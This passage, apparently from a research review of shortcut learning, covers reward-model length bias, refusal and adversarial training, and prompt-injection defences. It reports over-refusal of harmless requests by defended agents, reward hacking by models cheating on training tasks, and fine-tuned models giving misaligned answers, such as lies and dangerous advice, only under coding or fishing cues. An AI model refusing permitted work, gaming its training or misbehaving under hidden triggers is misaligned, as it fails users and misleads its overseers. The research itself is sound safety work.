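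Automatic methods often assume that a model learns the shortcut before the intended feature. One method, Just Train Twice, trains a model briefly, treats its errors as likely counterexamples, and trains again with more weight on them. With two shortcuts, the result can depend on when the first training stops. After one epoch on UrbanCars, an ordinary model's answers matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were between 71% and 72%. Li and colleagues tried both stopping points:

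| First training | Accuracy lost when only background misleads | Accuracy lost when only object misleads |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 15.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Stopped after one epoch | 8.1 points | 13.3 points |
| Stopped after two epochs | 23.3 points | 5.3 points |

Each choice reduced one shortcut's effect and increased the other's.

Testing each suspected shortcut separately can also miss shortcuts. In Alavi's experiment with eight shortcuts, changing one rarely changed the network's answer, because the other seven together had more influence. A test that counted changed answers found no shortcuts in three of five runs, while a test that measured changes in the network's score for each label found all eight. Ravuru and Srivastava also looked for changed predictions when they tested BERT's reliance on cues in MNLI, so a cue that appeared unused may still have had some influence.

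Even a sensitive test checks only the features that someone thought to change. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that most evaluations confirm that a model avoids particular known shortcuts but do not show that it uses the intended features. *MiMu* (2025) presents a method for reducing several shortcuts in transformers, the type of network behind BERT and most later language models. It lists unknown shortcuts and interactions between shortcuts as unsolved problems.

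## The same remedy in safety and preference training

Developers often train chat models for behaviours such as giving answers that people prefer or refusing harmful requests. Shortcuts arise in the same way as in NLI. If preferred answers are usually long, or harmful requests usually contain alarming words, a model can learn to respond to the length or the words.

### Reward models that favour long answers

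A reward model scores a chat model's responses. Developers use the scores to train the chat model, or have it write several responses and keep the one with the highest score. The reward model itself learns from comparisons, each made up of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. In the standard formula,

*P*(A is preferred to B) = σ(*s*(A) − *s*(B))

where *s* is the score and σ is the same function as in the DPO formula. A lead of two points gives A an 88% chance of being preferred.

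*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that if the chosen response is the longer one in 80% of comparisons, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy just by measuring length. In the paper's own training data of 700,000 comparisons, the chosen response was longer about 60% of the time. Bold text, bullet points and stock opening phrases can serve as shortcuts too. A chat model trained on that reward model's scores learns to produce these features whether or not they improve the answer.

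Liu, Xiong and colleagues tried to break such links without listing them. They gave each prompt the responses to two other prompts, chosen at random, alongside its own two. The six responses form 15 pairs, of which 14 are new:

- Eight pairs match one of the prompt's own responses with a response to another prompt. The prompt's own response wins, even if it was the rejected one in the original comparison.
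- Six pairs contain only responses to other prompts and count as ties.

Across the pairs of the first kind, each response wins four times with its own prompt and loses four times with other prompts. Its length and formatting are the same each time, so they cannot predict the winner. The balance was only partial because the original comparisons stayed in the training data. The researchers also took a random half of the new pairs and kept only those that an ordinary reward model judged poorly, which left 2.4 million examples in total.

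A response to the wrong prompt is easy to reject, so these pairs mainly teach relevance. A reward model could fit them by checking relevance first and still preferring the longer of two relevant answers. To test for this kind of failure, Liu and colleagues added "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen responses in the training data. They then added the phrase to a random subset of a chat model's answers and had each reward model pick the best answer to each prompt. The model trained with swapped responses picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model, so the benefit extended to choices between relevant answers.

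With the swaps, a nine-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy on difficult chat comparisons rose from 51.5% to 65.6%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%. Liu and colleagues suggest that style matters less in maths and coding comparisons, which would explain why reasoning accuracy didn't rise, but not why it fell. The new model was also trained on over three times as much data, so the swaps may not account for the whole improvement.

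When picking the best of eight responses, the new reward model chose answers averaging 1,770 characters, compared with 3,072 for the ordinary reward model. A chat model trained with DPO on the new model's choices had a length-adjusted win rate of 52.5% against GPT-4, up from 33.5% with the ordinary reward model. ODIN, an earlier method that corrects only for length, reached 48.3%. Much of the gain therefore probably came from reducing reliance on length, the one shortcut researchers already knew how to correct.

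### Editing the quality of an answer

Minimally edited pairs offer a more precise signal than swapped responses because both answers address the prompt. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) used such pairs in Crome, a method described in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*. A language model lists the qualities that matter for an answer, such as factual accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one quality, and the better version becomes the chosen response.

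These edits can create the problem that Joshi and He found in NLI, where editors changed a shortcut along with the label. For example, a clearer answer may also be longer, so the pair rewards length as well as clarity. Crome therefore shows the same two answers again with an unrelated question and labels them a tie. If Δ is the difference between their scores, the loss for a tie is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

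which is lowest when Δ is zero. The model must then score the answers equally when neither is relevant, although one is still longer.

Srivastava and colleagues trained three versions of the nine-billion-parameter model on a different set of comparisons. These are the RewardBench results:

| Training data | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comparisons | 97.9% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% | 81.2% |
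| With swapped responses | 97.1% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% | 82.5% |
| Crome | 97.5% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% | 87.8% |

The advantage on difficult chat comparisons was inconsistent. Across three base models and two types of reward model, swapped responses did better than Crome on this category in three of six cases. The ties seemed to help, since every version of Crome with some kind of tie was more robust than the version with only quality edits.

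None of the edits targeted a particular shortcut, so Srivastava and colleagues could test whether the benefit extended to changes that Crome had not trained on. Crome did better than the other two models on 21 of 23 changes that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text or code. But its accuracy was still 19.8% lower on the altered comparisons than on the unaltered ones, only a slightly smaller drop than the 21.5% for the model trained with swapped responses. Most of Crome's advantage on altered comparisons therefore came from its higher accuracy on unaltered ones.

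### Two ways for a refusal to go wrong

A model trained to refuse harmful requests can fail by complying with a harmful request or by refusing a harmless one. If it has learned to react to alarming words, it may do both. It might refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer process, yet comply with a dangerous request that is worded mildly.

In the terms of the earlier number task, the question about the frozen process is a shortcut-only counterexample, because it contains the alarming word but has no harmful purpose. The mildly worded dangerous request is an intended-only counterexample. Training on only one kind can push the model towards a simple policy, such as refusing everything, so a test needs to measure both refusals of harmless requests and compliance with dangerous ones.

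When Srivastava and colleagues used Crome to pick the best of several responses from a chat model, the chosen responses complied with harmful requests less often than those picked by the other two reward models, and refused harmless requests at a similar rate. The advantage grew with the number of responses to choose from. This suggests that better comparisons can reduce one error without increasing the other, although the researchers used the reward model only to select responses, not to retrain the chat model.

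### Sampling more kinds of harmful request

Adversarial training for refusals usually takes a fixed set of harmful prompts and searches for small changes to their numerical representations that would make the model comply, according to *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. It then trains the model to refuse despite those changes. This protects against requests whose representations are close to those of the training prompts, but a translated or past-tense version may have a very different representation, which would explain why such requests still succeed.

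The paper's method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), generates more starting points. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. For each of 100 harmful behaviours, this model receives a harmful answer and writes 1,000 prompts that might have led to it. The researchers keep the 16 prompts that work best against the model they are training. They then apply the usual numerical changes to the resulting 1,600 prompts, and add a penalty for altering the model's answers to ordinary requests.

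The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. The first two columns give the share of 100 test behaviours for which an attack succeeded. The last column gives the share of requests the model answered from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

| Training | Attacks written by a diffusion model | Any of five types of attack | Harmless look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
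| Fixed prompts with numerical changes | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| The same plus automatically optimised attacks | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts without numerical changes | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

DAT cut the worst-case attack success rate from 77% for the best earlier method to 36%, and in Qwen2.5-14B from 75% to 18%. But the improvement came almost entirely from the attacks in the first column, which used the same method as DAT's training prompts. The other four types of attack succeeded at most 13% of the time against either DAT or the fixed-prompt method. The test behaviours came from a different collection, so the model had not simply memorised its training prompts, but the results do not show how well it would handle rewordings from another source. None of the five tests used past-tense or translated requests, although failures on such requests had motivated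 the method.

More varied prompts helped in this setting. Increasing the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 reduced the success rate of the diffusion attacks from 54% to 22%, while the model still answered about 40% of the harmless look-alikes. The choice of prompts also mattered. The model resisted 78% of attacks with the 16 most effective prompts per behaviour, 39% with the 16 least effective, and 46% with just one effective prompt.

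Selecting training examples in a similar way did harm in question answering, probably because it concentrated flawed questions in the training data. In safety training, the correct response to a prompt that elicits harmful content is always a refusal, so selection is less likely to pick out mislabelled examples.

DAT added no harmless look-alikes to the training data, and the share of these that Llama answered fell by about 20 points (last column), as it did with the earlier methods. Rebalancing the training objective could restore most of this helpfulness, but the model then resisted attacks only about as well as those trained with the earlier methods.

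Another defence in the same comparison, Circuit Breakers, did include harmless look-alikes in its training data, which contained XSTest. It alters the model's internal representations of harmful content. The trained model answered 67.2% of XSTest requests, slightly more than the original model, but at least one attack succeeded for 94% of the harmful behaviours. Because the model was trained on the XSTest requests, the 67.2% figure is an unreliable measure of how it would treat new ones. The two defences also differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the look-alikes.

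### Lost ability in agents

Wrongful refusals can do more harm when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task in several steps with tools such as a file system or a calendar. Agents are also open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that the agent reads. Developers train models on examples of harmless and malicious content to help them resist these attacks. *The Autonomy Tax* (Li and Zhao, 2026) measured how such training affects ordinary work.

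Each agent had 97 tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging work, and up to ten steps for each. About 30% of the tool results contained an added phrase that sounded like an attack. The defences were StruQ, which marks the boundary between instructions and outside data; SecAlign, which uses DPO; and Meta's version of SecAlign.

| Model | Defence | Valid first action | Tasks completed |
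|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 96.9% | 86.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | StruQ | 22.7% | 80.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | SecAlign | 52.6% | 63.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Meta SecAlign | 94.8% | 85.6% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 97.9% | 50.5% |
| Mistral-7B | StruQ | 23.7% | 14.4% |
| Mistral-7B | SecAlign | 53.6% | 1.0% |

The agent took its first action before reading any tool results, so the added phrases cannot explain the failures at that step. SecAlign models often refused outright. One replied that it could not access files, although the instructions gave it a tool for doing so. StruQ models usually produced an action in the wrong format, which looks more like a lost skill than a response to a shortcut.

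Li and Zhao argue that early errors trap the agent in a loop of failed attempts until it runs out of steps. This fits Mistral with SecAlign, which ran out of steps on 99% of tasks. But Llama with StruQ failed at the first step on 77% of tasks and still completed 80%, so it usually recovered. The drop in completed tasks depends heavily on the model and the defence. Meta SecAlign completed only one percentage point fewer tasks than undefended Llama-3-8B, but it was built on a newer version of Llama, and the study gives no undefended task score for that version.

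Tests on separate prompts give stronger evidence of a shortcut. A model that reacts to particular words would refuse harmless text that contains them and miss attacks that avoid them. Li and Zhao wrote 61 harmless pieces of technical text with words such as "bypass" and "override", as in a request to override timeout settings. Llama-3-8B refused none of them without a defence, 70.5% with StruQ and 24.6% with SecAlign. On 289 malicious prompts, many of which avoided obvious attack language, its refusal rate fell from 82.7% without a defence to 37.4% with StruQ and 26.7% with SecAlign.

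These percentages do not measure how often the errors occur in normal use, because Li and Zhao chose the prompts to expose them. They also counted only refusals as successful defences, although a model can also resist a hidden instruction by ignoring it and continuing with its task. They tested models with seven or eight billion parameters and acknowledge that the size of the effects may differ in other models. They did not test an obvious addition to the training data, harmless technical text that contains the same words.

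### Good examples that confine a bad behaviour

Training data sometimes demonstrate behaviour that developers do not want. When a language model learns from examples of insecure code given to users without warning, it can begin to lie or give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. One proposed remedy is to mix examples of good behaviour into the training data.

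Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether this removes the bad behaviour or only limits it to certain contexts. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful, harmless answers to ordinary chat requests. They then asked the models eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and sampled 100 answers to each. In a second test, they added a coding cue, an instruction to answer as a Python string.

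Without the cue, the models seemed almost entirely well behaved. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. With the cue, the rates were much higher:

| Share of insecure code in training | GPT-4o with the cue | GPT-4.1 with the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Reducing insecure code from 90% to 20% of the training data hardly changed GPT-4o's behaviour in the coding context, and some misalignment remained there even at 5%.

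A model can fit such a mixture by behaving badly when a prompt looks like a coding task and well otherwise. The good examples were ordinary chats, so they did little to discourage that rule. Good answers to coding requests would contradict it, but Dubiński and colleagues did not include any in their mixtures.

They found the same pattern when the good and bad examples were much more alike. In a set of recipes, every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were for fish, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question about making money mentioned the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when a question about boredom mentioned a fishing trip. These rates are much lower than with the coding cue, but the paired questions differ by only a few words.

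That close match matters because test prompt length can also affect the result. *When Does Interleaving Prevent Emergent Misalignment?* uses Qwen-2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to examine why studies disagree about mixing in good data. It attributes much of the disagreement to the evaluation, because longer prompts substantially changed the measured rate of misalignment. The coding cue adds several lines to each prompt, so length may contribute to its effect, but length is less likely to explain the fish results.

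### Good examples after the bad ones

Developers may discover a bad behaviour only after training, then try to correct it with further fine-tuning. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training models first on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 good chat examples. After all 10,000, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding cue, about ten times the rate without it. That is roughly 10 of 2,400 answers, all from two of the eight questions.

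A second stage of training on new examples alone left far less of the bad behaviour than mixing did, although the two experiments used different amounts of data. Training this way makes the model lose some of what the original data taught, which is usually a drawback but is the purpose of the second stage here.

Another remedy is inoculation prompting, which is unrelated to the diagnostic called inoculation by fine-tuning. During training, developers add an instruction that asks for the bad behaviour, so the model can treat the behaviour as following that instruction. They remove the instruction after training. Dubiński and colleagues found that this too can leave the behaviour tied to a context. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under such an instruction, then asked it the eight open questions with the instruction restored. 21.6% of its answers were misaligned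 when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself.

The wording that triggers the behaviour can be hard to predict. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports that instructions with the opposite meaning, or with only some of the same words, can also bring it back. The paper instead proposes training a small LoRA adapter on the unwanted behaviour and attaching it while the model learns its main task. Because the adapter already supplies the behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to learn it. Once the adapter was removed, the model had fewer unexpected triggers than after inoculation prompting. However, the version with the fewest triggers also retained less of what the model was meant to learn, and Riché and colleagues could not measure the overall improvement precisely.

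Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial, and they did not test reinforcement learning. They point to a more realistic 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models learned to cheat on their training tasks during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat requests then removed the misalignment from tests that resembled chats, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of agents. A developer who does not know which training examples caused the problem would also struggle to guess which contexts to test.
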